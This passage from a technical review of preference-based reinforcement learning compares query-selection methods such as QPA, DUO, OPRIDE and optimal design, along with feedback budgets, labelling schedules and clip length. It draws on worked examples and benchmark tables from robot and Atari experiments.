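It does not show exactly why. The gain could come from matching the policy or from finer comparisons between good behaviours, because an improving agent's recent segments are also its better ones. In the earlier example, one stored segment in ten showed the robot upright, so only about seven of 700 random pairs compared two upright segments. If nine in ten recent segments show the robot upright, about 567 of 700 random pairs do.

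Misalignment also cannot fully explain why disagreement sampling gives disappointing results. Hu and colleagues note that on-policy algorithms avoid the problem because their clips are always recent. Christiano and colleagues used such algorithms, and disagreement sampling still made performance worse on some of their tasks.

### What the error bound assumes

A short proof supports the idea of fitting the reward where the policy goes. Let $Q^\pi_r(s,a)$ be the expected return under the true reward $r$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. The agent has an estimate $\hat Q$, which it learns from the reward model's output. The proof assumes two things, both averaged over the visitation distribution $d^\pi$: the learned reward differs from the true one by at most $\epsilon$, and $\hat Q$ differs from the exact values for the learned reward by at most $\alpha$.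 Then

$$\lVert Q^\pi_r - \hat Q \rVert_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, an average reward error of 0.02 contributes at most 2 to the average error in value. Reward errors in states the policy never visits contribute nothing.

Hu and colleagues present the bound as an aid to intuition. It is a weak guide to learning because it covers only the evaluation of the current policy. Suppose a policy always turns left at a junction and earns 5. Turning right would earn 10, but the reward model assigns it 0. Both $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ can then be zero, and the agent will keep turning left.

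Comparisons may also fail to make $\epsilon$ small. Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point. A constant error of 1 per step adds 100 to the bound, even though it changes no decision in episodes of fixed length. The proof also uses the same average for the state one step later, which is exact only if another step of the policy leaves the visitation distribution unchanged.

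### Benchmark results

The full method, QPA, combines recent queries with two other changes. Until feedback ends, half of the agent's training experience comes from recent trajectories. QPA also cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs to train the reward model. A scripted rater answered the queries. The table gives the average return or success rate at the end of training over five runs, with standard deviations.

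| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 79 ± 89 | 503 ± 86 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 65% ± 43 | 92% ± 17 |
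| Door-open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 84% ± 15 | 100% ± 0 |

In all 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues report, QPA had a higher average than both PEBBLE and SURF, a method that adds artificial labels to PEBBLE. The gain on Walker-walk is far larger than the spread between runs, but on the robot-arm tasks it is a few points, with standard deviations of up to 43.

These figures come from using all three changes together. When Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time, recent queries alone helped, but the best results also required the change in training experience. QPA also beat PEBBLE on Cheetah-run with 100 answers from two people, although both were members of the research team.

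### Whether recent clips are enough

The junction example also illustrates the main objection to on-policy selection. Raters' answers make the reward model accurate in states the policy already visits but leave it under-constrained in distant ones. If better behaviour lies elsewhere, the agent finds it only by chance. For example, if a robot has learned to crawl, raters' answers would mainly help it crawl better.

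Hu and colleagues reply that querying older clips would not solve this, because a random draw from the buffer also finds high-reward behaviour only by chance. Since raters can answer only a few questions, they prefer to use those questions to improve what the agent is doing now, and leave the search for new behaviour to the reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. It rewards a policy for varying its actions, and QPA performed worse without that reward.

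Two versions of QPA drew 20 or 50 per cent of their queries from the entire replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell. This is good evidence against querying random old clips, but it does not fully answer the objection. An improving agent's past behaviour is mostly worse than its current behaviour, so these queries mainly showed behaviour it had already outgrown. The test did not include clips chosen because they might lead to better behaviour.

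The maze experiment in *PB²* comes closer to separating the two issues. Querying only recent behaviour left the single agent in a dead end, as the objection predicts, but PEBBLE, which can query older clips, did no better on average. The three diverse policies found the way out even though the program queried only their recent trajectories. This suggests that old clips are a poor source of queries, as the reply claims, but that soft actor-critic's varied actions can't be relied on for all the exploration.

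The size of the recent buffer is also a compromise. Hu and colleagues tried buffers of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories. With 50, QPA lost its advantage on Quadruped-run. A buffer of 5 was not always better than one of 10, possibly because clips from so few trajectories look alike and give the rater little to compare.

*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) seeks feedback on behaviour just outside what the current policy produces. Reward models tend to fail on behaviour unlike their training data, and failures close to the policy directly mislead its next update. The method therefore steers the agent into thinly sampled regions near its policy, then mixes familiar and unfamiliar trajectories in the queries. It used feedback more efficiently than earlier methods on continuous control tasks. This result is consistent with the 20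 and 50 per cent test if the usefulness of unfamiliar clips depends on their kind, because an agent is much more likely to move into a neighbouring region than to return to its old behaviour.

### Likelihood in place of recency

The age of a clip is only a rough guide to whether the policy would still produce it. An old clip may show a gait that the agent still uses, and a recent one may show a stumble. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, measure the match directly and combine it with uncertainty and variety:

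1. For every stored trajectory, the program adds up the log-probabilities that the current policy assigns to the actions in it, $O(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$.
2. It standardises these scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then samples trajectories in proportion to the result, with negative values set to zero.
3. It cuts the sampled trajectories into segments, pairs them at random and discards every pair for which all the reward models predict the same winner.
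4. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability, and keeps those with the largest gaps.
5. It groups similar pairs by a clustering algorithm and sends the rater one pair from each group.

A trajectory two standard deviations above the average is twice as likely to be sampled as one only one standard deviation above. Trajectories at or below the average are never sampled, so this rule also excludes much of the agent's experience.

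The gap in step 4 is easy to compute and suits small ensembles. For example, predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a gap of 0.8. Step 3 removes pairs on which all the models are wrong in the same way, such as the pair in the previous section for which every model gave the upright robot a probability of 0.05. If the policy starts to exploit the error, on-policy sampling may bring more such pairs into the pool, but step 3 then discards them.

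For the clustering, Feng and colleagues describe each pair by the difference in predicted reward between its two segments at every step. B-Pref's coverage rule used raw states and could count two copies of the same gait as very different. The new description avoids this but depends on the reward model. If the model predicts the same rewards for an upright robot and an upside-down one, the clustering treats pairs that show them as interchangeable.

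Feng and colleagues compared DUO with five other methods on three locomotion tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. DUO did best on most of them. It fell slightly behind QPA on Cheetah-run. On Door-open, all the methods ended up at a similar level, but DUO needed only about 2,760 queries, while the others used almost their whole budget. QPA also did slightly better than DUO when the scripted rater sometimes gave wrong answers.

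Clustering reduces the number of queries per session, so DUO's query budget lasts further into training. Feng and colleagues therefore gave the other methods a similarly long querying period on Quadruped-walk. All of them improved, so part of DUO's original lead came from timing, but DUO still performed best. Removing any one of DUO's three criteria made it perform worse.

A person also tried to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg, using 150 queries with DUO and 150 with PEBBLE. The robot succeeded in all ten trials after training with DUO, but hardly stood up after training with PEBBLE. Because the test had only one teacher, it shows little about how well other people would do.

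Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also choose queries by their likelihood under the current policy. Their method, PoLiCER, outperformed existing methods on a range of locomotion and robot-arm tasks. But they warn that this sampling rule can make the raters' guidance too local, so that the reward model overfits early answers and the agent overestimates the value of its behaviour. PoLiCER therefore also resets the reward model and the value estimates at times during training. This warning, from researchers who use on-policy selection themselves, supports the objection to it.

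### Optimistic selection

A program can also select pairs that show behaviour the policy is likely to adopt next. Nabail and colleagues do this in UBP2 by prioritising pairs whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain. Training pushes the policy towards behaviour with high predicted reward, so an error in that prediction will soon affect what the agent does. Uncertainty about the reward for staying motionless matters much less if even the highest estimate is low.

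On ten robot-arm tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1 per cent over the whole of training, compared with 60.8 for RUNE and 62.6 for a version of UBP2 that did not use uncertainty. When Nabail and colleagues turned off only the optimistic selection, the average fell to 69.3, so the choice of queries accounts for about half of UBP2's gain over the version without uncertainty.

The success rate fell on all ten tasks, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but more than a third of the total loss came from Sweep Into, where success dropped from 36.4 to 11.2 per cent. On six of the other tasks, the loss was less than five percentage points. In a separate test on difficult tasks, optimistic selection also beat disagreement and entropy sampling.

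Optimism helps most with behaviour that the reward model overrates. In the earlier example, a leftover weight of +0.5 on time upside down gives tumbling a high predicted reward, so the program would tend to select a clip of tumbling, and the rater could correct the mistake. If the model confidently underrates a behaviour, the program is unlikely to select clips of it.

Nabail and colleagues also prove that the agent's average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, that the planner always finds the best plan, and that errors in the value estimates add up slowly enough. The result is in terms of episodes of interaction rather than queries, so it does not show how many answers the agent needs.

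### Information about which policy is best

*Information-directed reward learning*, which Lindner and colleagues proposed in 2021, gets closer to the expected value of information. Instead of what an answer reveals about the reward, Lindner and colleagues measure what it reveals about the optimal policy. Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and collects candidate policies, each of them optimal for some plausible reward. It finds the two candidates, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, whose difference in return is most uncertain. It then chooses the query whose answer $y_q$ gives the most information about that difference:

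$$q^* = \arg\max_q\; I\big(J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2);\; y_q \mid D\big).$$

Suppose one candidate policy walks 10 units and uses 6 units of energy, while the other walks 8 units and uses 2. If distance has a weight of 1 and energy a weight of $w$, the first policy's return exceeds the second's by $2 + 4w$. The first policy is better if $w$ is −0.2, and the second is better if $w$ is −1. A query about energy would show which policy is better, but a query about ways of lying still would not help choose between them, however uncertain its answer.

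The time an agent spends upside down matters only if some plausible reward makes tumbling the best policy. If one does, a tumbling policy is among the candidates, and the program can include it in a question to raters even if the agent has never tumbled, which on-policy selection cannot do.

Feng and colleagues call the approach promising but computationally demanding. It approximates the distribution over rewards with a matrix of second derivatives, which would have ten billion entries for a network with 100,000 parameters.

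Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, use a cheaper measure for choosing queries from existing recordings. They train several reward models and, for each one, a value function $V_i$ that estimates future return. The program then looks for the pair of trajectories with the largest

$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)) - (V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2))\,\big|.$$

Suppose $V_1$ gives trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ values of 10 and 4, while $V_2$ gives them 5 and 9. $V_1$ puts $\tau_1$ ahead by 6 and $V_2$ puts $\tau_2$ ahead by 4, so the score is 10. If the functions differed only by a constant, the score would be zero.

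The score also reflects how much is at stake. If all four values were ten times as large, the score would rise to 100, but disagreement between predicted preferences would barely change, because the Bradley–Terry formula already turns gaps of 6 and −4 into probabilities close to 1 and 0.

The table compares this rule with random and disagreement sampling on seven robot-arm tasks, with ten queries per task. All three versions trained the policy the same way, giving less weight to future rewards where the value estimates were most uncertain. The scores are normalised returns averaged over five runs.

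| Task | Random | Disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Picking from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Closing a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Closing a tap | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Disagreement sampling did no better than random choice on average, and OPRIDE beat both by about 25 points. The first two tasks account for roughly two thirds of OPRIDE's lead over random choice. The comparison also puts disagreement sampling at a disadvantage, since Shin and colleagues suggested that even 25 answers are too few for an ensemble's disagreement to be informative.

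Yang and colleagues also tested information-directed reward learning. On ten robot-arm tasks it averaged 57.0, compared with 65.3 for OPRIDE and 30.4 for the method of Shin and colleagues, which selects pairs by disagreement. On six maze tasks the averages were 52.8, 56.8 and 27.1, in the same order. The two methods that select pairs for information about the best policy scored well above the disagreement method on both sets of tasks, although OPRIDE's scores also benefit from its different way of training the policy.

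Some of these tasks are poor tests of a reward model. With every reward set to zero, the policy scored 57.5 on pushing an object, almost the same as OPRIDE's 59.1. The queries did matter on sweeping, where the policy scored 29.0 with zero rewards and OPRIDE scored 78.5.

A proof for an idealised version of the method splits the final policy's shortfall into two parts. The first comes from the limited recordings and shrinks as their number $N$ grows. The second comes from the limited answers and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ queries, so halving it takes about four times as many queries. More answers do not reduce the first part, because raters can only compare recorded behaviour.

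### Randomised exploration and experimental design

A live agent can go out and produce the behaviour that a useful query needs. The method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues does this by training policies on randomly drawn rewards. It assumes a reward that is linear in known features, and uses their version of the information matrix, here called $V$, to track which directions the queries have covered. One cycle runs as follows:

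1. The program fits the reward weights $\hat\theta$ to all the answers and trains a policy on them.
2. It draws other weights $\tilde\theta$ from a normal distribution centred on $\hat\theta$, with a covariance proportional to $V^{-1}$. It trains a second policy on these.
3. It runs both policies and stores the two trajectories as a candidate pair, without asking the rater.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the stored pairs would, if labelled, increase the determinant of the matrix by a set factor, $1 + C$.
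5. It chooses the most informative of the stored pairs, sends them to the rater as a batch, and starts again.

The randomly drawn rewards vary most where the answers have constrained them least. If no query has involved a robot upside down, some draws will reward time spent upside down. Training on such a draw produces a robot that turns over, and the program can compare it with the best policy so far. Every candidate pair therefore includes a policy that would be nearly optimal if the drawn reward were true. This directly addresses the objection to on-policy selection, but each draw requires training another policy.

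Step 5 uses *D-optimal design*, a classical technique for planning experiments. A larger determinant of $V$ means a smaller volume of plausible weights. Adding a pair with feature difference $x$ multiplies the determinant by $1 + x^\top V^{-1} x$, and the program repeatedly adds the pair with the largest factor. Suppose $V$ has the value 1 in a direction that no query has covered. A pair that differs by 1 in that direction doubles the determinant. A second copy multiplies it by only 1.5, and a third by 1.33. Near-copies therefore add less and less within a batch, unlike in disagreement sampling. The program stops once the determinant reaches the value it would have if the rater had judged every stored pair once, which often takes fewer queries than judging them all.

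The guarantee concerns *cumulative regret*, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the optimum over $T$ rounds. (This is a different quantity from the regret that Knox and colleagues attribute to raters.) Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

$$\sqrt{(1+C)\,\kappa\, d^3\, T},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the same exponentially growing factor as in the result of Zhan and colleagues. The average shortfall per round falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Four times as many features make the bound eight times as large. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so raters can do their work in a few sessions.

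The guarantee holds if raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula when they compare whole trajectories, and if the reinforcement learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward weights. Deep reinforcement learning often fails to do that. The theory also does not guarantee that optimal design saves queries. In the worst case, any method with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ needs a number of queries proportional to $T$.

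A simpler variant, which explores without trying to perform well along the way, needs about $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ queries to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, compared with $\kappa^2 d^2/\varepsilon^2$ for Zhan and colleagues. With ten features and a largest reward difference of 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000 and the first figure is about 2,200 times smaller than the second, although the constants that both formulas omit could change this ratio.

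Agnihotri and Jain (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, use random draws when some comparisons already exist, possibly from a rater of limited competence. Their method maintains distributions over both the reward and how the environment works, and explores to identify the best policy. They prove a bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one on average, and an approximate version of the method beat earlier methods on simulated tasks and image generation.

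Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their method on one simple task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a program in place of the rater and ten runs per version. Agents trained with and without optimal design performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, but the version with optimal design reached the highest return and used far fewer queries. Because balancing a pole takes little exploration, the experiment hardly tests whether random draws can lead an agent to good behaviour it would otherwise miss.

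## Feedback budgets and the timing of queries

Even with well-chosen pairs, someone has to decide how many questions to ask and when to ask them. Without early answers, the policy trains on the output of an untrained reward model and may learn behavior that is hard to undo. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues therefore trained the reward model for 200 passes over its first labels before the policy began to learn.

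Raters asked later in training can judge behaviour that doesn't exist at the start. Clips of an untrained robot twitching can't show which of two running gaits is better, and each label used on them leaves one fewer for clips of running. Christiano and colleagues balance early and late feedback by asking often at first and less often later, which they call label annealing.

### The robot schedule, label by label

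On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons come from a randomly initialised policy before training starts. After $T$ frames of training, the labelling rate is proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}.$$

The rate falls to half its starting value after 2 million frames, a quarter after 6 million and an eighth after 14 million. Integrating the rate shows that the number of labels collected during training grows as $\ln(1 + T/2{,}000{,}000)$, so it rises by the same amount each time $T + 2{,}000{,}000$ doubles.

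The table applies this schedule to 700 labels and a run of 14 million frames, a length chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Stage of the run | Labels | Labels per million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 175 | – |
| 0 to 2 million frames | 175 | 88 |
| 2 to 6 million frames | 175 | 44 |
| 6 to 14 million frames | 175 | 22 |

Half the labels arrive by the end of the first 2 million frames, which is one seventh of the run. The last 8 million frames make up more than half of the run but receive only a quarter of the labels. At a constant rate, 75 of the 525 labels collected during training would arrive in the first 2 million frames and 300 in the last 8 million.

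The schedule suits a robot that learns to walk early and spends the rest of the run refining its gait. If the robot crawls for 6 million frames before learning to walk, raters have only 175 answers left to teach it about walking.

### Labels that drop out on Atari

On Atari, 500 of the 5,500 labels (9 per cent instead of 25) come from the random policy. The program then lowers the labelling rate every 5 million frames, roughly in proportion to $5{,}000{,}000/(T + 5{,}000{,}000)$. A run of 50 million steps therefore uses about 1,700 labels in the first 5 million steps and about 170 in the last 5 million.

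The reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 labels, so the oldest start to drop out just before step 10 million, and all 500 labels from the random policy are gone by about step 14 million. At the end of the run, the oldest label still in use dates from about step 6.7 million.

Most of the lost labels compare one clip of poor play with another. Losing them does little harm as long as the policy plays well and the network retains what it learned from them. But a skilled Breakout agent seldom misses the ball, so raters seldom see a miss to penalize in recent clips. If later training happened to raise the learned reward for missing the ball, few labels in the buffer would correct it.

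Ibarz and colleagues instead kept every label and trained on random samples from all of them. With 6,800 labels, the latest 500 make up 7 per cent of the training data, compared with 17 per cent in a buffer of 3,000. Keeping every label helps the reward model retain what it learned early on but makes it slower to respond to new behaviour. Neither group compared the two approaches.

### When raters fall behind

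These schedules depend on raters answering on time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet, and on Atari they could start up to half an hour early or late. An Atari run took about a day, so the agent took roughly 2 million steps an hour. The schedule requires nearly 700 answers in the first hour of training. If a rater starts an hour late and then catches up, many of those answers will be about behaviour from a later stage of training than planned.

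Christiano and colleagues attribute the irregular progress of one simulated robot, Hopper, to a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule. They had only one run per task with human raters, so it is unknown how much such a lapse harms learning.

In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, a scripted rater gave feedback every 100,000 training steps, while human raters gave it about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps. If the policy found a flaw in the reward model just after a session with human raters, it could exploit the flaw for more than a million steps before anyone could correct it. Any difference in results between human and scripted raters may therefore be partly due to how often they gave feedback.

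### What a larger budget buys

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained agents with 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted labels. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 they slightly outperformed them. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward guides the agent better because it gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward later.

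"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage and the computing for a run cost about \$25, so asking fewer questions could not cut the total by much more than half.

Ibarz and colleagues compared four feedback budgets on nine Atari games. They scaled the whole labeling schedule in proportion to the budget, including the labels collected before training, so the experiment varies the amount of feedback but not its timing. The last column uses their estimate that a person labels 750 pairs an hour.

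| Total labels | Labels before training | Hours of labelling |
|---|---|---|
| 6,800 | 500 | 9.1 |
| 3,400 | 250 | 4.5 |
| 1,700 | 125 | 2.3 |
| 1,133 | 83 | 1.5 |

Agents that also had expert demonstrations beat pure imitation on six of the nine games, even with the smallest label budget. More labels improved their performance further on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Hero and Q\*bert, the games where demonstrations help most. Without demonstrations, a larger budget did not improve performance on Hero. On Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 labels outscored one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

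The scores without demonstrations show how unreliable the benefit of extra labels can be:

| Game | 3,400 labels | 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 |

Doubling the feedback budget raised the score in three games and lowered it in two. With only three runs per setting, some of these differences are probably noise. Still, the results fit the idea that extra labels help only if exploration has produced clips worth comparing.

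The value of a larger budget also depends on who answers the queries. A few scripted labels were enough to solve Pong, but with human raters the agent improved significantly when it received more labels. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that their human raters made mistakes on 5 to 10 per cent of queries. Some of the extra labels may have outweighed those mistakes.

The choice of clips can matter more than their number. The next table, from *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives average returns over five runs. In QPA, raters compare only clips of recent behaviour.

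| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 | 672 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 803 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 | 862 |
| Cheetah-run | 60 | 301 | 529 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 | 653 |
| Cheetah-run | 140 | 499 | 648 |
| Quadruped-run | 600 | 167 | 404 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 | 496 |

On Walker-walk, QPA performed better with 60 answers than PEBBLE with 150, although QPA's other changes contributed to this. On Cheetah-run, neither method improved with more than 100 answers.

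### Constant, decaying and increasing schedules

Lee and colleagues tested timing more directly in B-Pref. They trained PEBBLE on three schedules with the same total number of queries, using an error-free scripted rater and ten runs per schedule. The constant schedule has the same number of queries in every session. The decaying schedule starts with twice that number and decreases, while the increasing schedule starts with half that number and increases.

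Neither alternative brought a large gain on most tasks, and Lee and colleagues describe both as less effective than the constant schedule. This suggests that a simple change of schedule probably won't help PEBBLE much, but it is much weaker evidence that timing doesn't matter.

One reason is that ten runs can be too few to detect a moderate effect. On Walker-walk, where an agent trained on the true reward scores about 950, PEBBLE's returns with 100 queries had a standard deviation of about 160 in Hu and colleagues' experiments. With that much variation, ten runs per schedule give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 200 points. An improvement of 50 or 100 points could easily go undetected.

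The exact shape of the decaying schedule is also unclear. Lee and colleagues give its formula as roughly $T/(t+T)$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the length of an episode. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a session every 30,000 steps, this formula would put a third or more of a ten-session budget into the first session, whereas doubling the first session would put only a fifth there.

Testing with an error-free scripted rater may make early questions look more useful than they would be with human raters. An untrained agent's clips often look alike, and Mu and colleagues found that people make more mistakes on close pairs. A scripted rater judges these pairs perfectly, so its early labels are as reliable as its late ones. With human raters, it might be better to wait for clips that are easier to tell apart. But human error might also be a reason to ask more questions early, since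 a reward model that learns from unreliable answers may need more of them before it can guide the policy at all.

The tasks also had *dense* rewards: the true reward varies from step to step even when the agent is far from success. In Walker-walk, for example, it depends on how upright the robot is and how fast it moves forward. Two clips of a robot falling over will usually differ in both, so the rater's answers are informative from the start. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where most early pairs are ties, it would probably be better to save the labels until the agent has scored. Lee and colleagues left out sparse rewards because they make exploration harder, and suggest them for future work.

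PEBBLE's design probably also makes timing less important. Its pre-exploration produces varied clips before the first query, which makes early labels more useful. Later queries can still include old behaviour because PEBBLE draws clips from stored experience. Moving a query from session two to session eight therefore changes the clips less than it would in a method that draws them only from recent behaviour.

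### Progress after the last question

The length of the querying period may matter more than how the questions are spread within it. Hu and colleagues found that QPA at first learned faster on Quadruped-walk and Quadruped-run than an agent trained on the true reward, but stopped improving after the queries ended. The budget of 1,000 queries, asked in sessions of 100 every 30,000 steps, lasted about 300,000 steps.

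A likely explanation is that the policy moved beyond the behaviour that raters had judged. The reward model was accurate for the gaits in the latest clips but had to extrapolate to better ones. QPA should be especially prone to this problem because it uses its whole feedback budget on behaviour close to the current policy.

However, when feedback ends, QPA also goes back to training the policy on samples drawn uniformly from the whole replay buffer, which could partly explain the stall.

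Hu and colleagues also ran QPA with a larger budget and queries throughout training. In this setup, QPA often learned faster than the agent trained on the true reward, and it reached a higher score on Quadruped-run. The experiment shows that the stall can be avoided, but it does not show whether the agent needed later answers or more answers.

DUO's competitors improved when Feng and colleagues gave them a longer querying period, and this result is more informative about timing. The experiments changed different things, which may explain why it seems to conflict with B-Pref's result. B-Pref moved queries between early and late sessions, while Feng and colleagues continued querying later into training, when the agent was producing new behaviour.

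### Clip length as part of the budget

The amount of work in a budget of 700 queries depends on how long the clips are. Christiano and colleagues found that an answer about longer clips was considerably more useful per clip but considerably less useful per frame. People needed a while just to understand what was happening in a short clip, while for longer clips, judging time rose roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which judging time was still roughly proportional to length, because shortening clips further would lose information without saving much time.

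The linear model from earlier helps explain the trade-off. Suppose one robot moves one unit further per step than another, and each unit is worth 0.05 to a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The information in an answer is again $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference in distance.

| Steps per clip | Gap in summed reward | Chance that the rater prefers the faster robot | Information per query |
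|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 51% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 62% | 23.5 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 92% | 175 |
| 100 | 5 | 99.3% | 66 |

When clips last a single step, the robots differ so little that the rater's answer is almost random, while at 100 steps the answer is nearly certain in advance. The best length lies in between and depends on how much the robots differ, so it may change as the agent improves and its clips become more alike.

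In this example, one robot is ahead by the same amount at every step, so information per frame also rises at first. In real clips, a robot may be ahead at one moment and behind at the next. If the differences at separate steps are unrelated, the squared total difference grows only in proportion to the clip's length. Information per frame is then almost level for short clips and falls as longer clips make answers more predictable, while information per query still rises over that range. This pattern is closer to what Christiano and colleagues found.

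Longer clips also give raters more context. On Q\*bert, an agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that its 1.7-second clips were too confusing to judge. Short clips don't confuse a scripted rater, so experiments that use one can make them look better than they would be for people.

*LEMUR* trains an agent for several raters with conflicting aims, such as running fast and saving energy, and fits a separate reward model to each rater's answers. Clip length mattered more there than the choice of pairs, but LEMUR's published algorithm draws every pair from the experience collected during pre-exploration. No selection rule could have picked pairs showing behaviour the policy learned later, so the finding doesn't show that the choice of pairs is unimportant in general.

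The same design separates when a question is asked from when its clips were recorded, since even LEMUR's last questions show behaviour from before training. On its version of the half-cheetah task, 260 queries per rater were enough for adequate policies, although agents learned faster and did better as the budget rose towards 5,200. This is surprising because Christiano and colleagues' agents did poorly when all their labels came from the start of training. Varied pre-exploration may explain the difference. The task may also be easy to learn from old clips, because much of the reward depends on speed, and pre-exploration can produce clips at many speeds.

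Another way to get more from a feedback budget is to reuse each answer. QPA cuts 20 shorter pairs, with 35 to 45 steps per clip, from each labelled pair of 50-step clips. In tests by Hu and colleagues, this usually, but not always, improved performance. A shortened pair can have the wrong label if the cut removed the moment that decided the rater's choice.

### Twenty times fewer new labels

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced the number of questions on a new task by training the reward model on other tasks first. They used *meta-learning*, which looks for starting weights that can adapt quickly to a new task. If $D_i$ is the set of labelled pairs for an earlier task $i$, $L$ the usual loss and $\alpha$ a step size, their method looks for the weights $\psi$ that minimise

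$$\sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big).$$

The expression $\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i)$ gives the weights after one training step on task $i$. The method therefore requires only that a single step from $\psi$ lead to a good fit, even if $\psi$ itself does not fit any task well.

Hejna and Sadigh tested this on six robot-arm tasks not used in the earlier training. They allowed one twentieth as many queries as the largest budgets used for PEBBLE, which had needed 25,000 queries to learn to open a drawer. Their agents succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time on almost all six tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful with the smaller budget. On three of the tasks, their agents performed almost as well with half the reduced budget.

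This reduction applies only to labels on the new task. The earlier training used ten tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 scripted comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million labels. Collecting that many is worthwhile if a program provides them and the results serve many new tasks, but it would not be if people had to provide them. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better when the new task is very different from the earlier ones.

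Hejna and Sadigh's results also provide some evidence about timing. In one experiment, a simulated cheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second, after the reward model had learned from ten other target speeds. About 100 queries were enough under all three feedback schedules they tried. PEBBLE fell far short of that performance with 1,000 queries, although it ran without its usual pre-exploration, which is known to help on locomotion tasks.

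The schedule probably mattered so little because the earlier tasks had already taught the reward model what it would otherwise have learned from early labels. It began with a good approximation of what running at a target speed involves, and had little left to learn except which speed the rater wanted. Questions asked at almost any stage of training could provide that information.

For the robot-arm tasks, Hejna and Sadigh also set the clip length to 25 steps and asked for feedback more often than the original PEBBLE did. Together, these changes also improved PEBBLE, another sign that its standard settings can be improved. With human raters, however, they let the policy train longer between sessions, hoping to collect more behaviour that reflected the current reward model.

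### Whether order itself matters

None of these experiments shows whether the same answers would have a different effect in a different order. Order should not affect the fitted reward model in principle, because the loss is a sum over all the answers. It can matter in practice if old answers drop out of the training data, or if each round of training starts from the previous round's weights.

Hejna and Sadigh avoid both problems. After every feedback session, they reset the reward model to the starting weights it learned from earlier tasks and refit it to all the answers on the new task. A version that continued training without resets generally did worse, but it also used a different training procedure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resetting.

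The order of raters' answers can also affect training through the policy. Suppose a robot's raters give one answer that favors moving forward over lying still and another that favors staying upright over tumbling. If the answer about moving forward comes first, the robot may learn to tumble forward and then have to unlearn it. If the answer about staying upright comes first, the robot may learn to stand before it tries to walk. The final reward model could be the same either way, but the first robot would have spent much of its training tumbling. The two robots would also have produced different clips during training.

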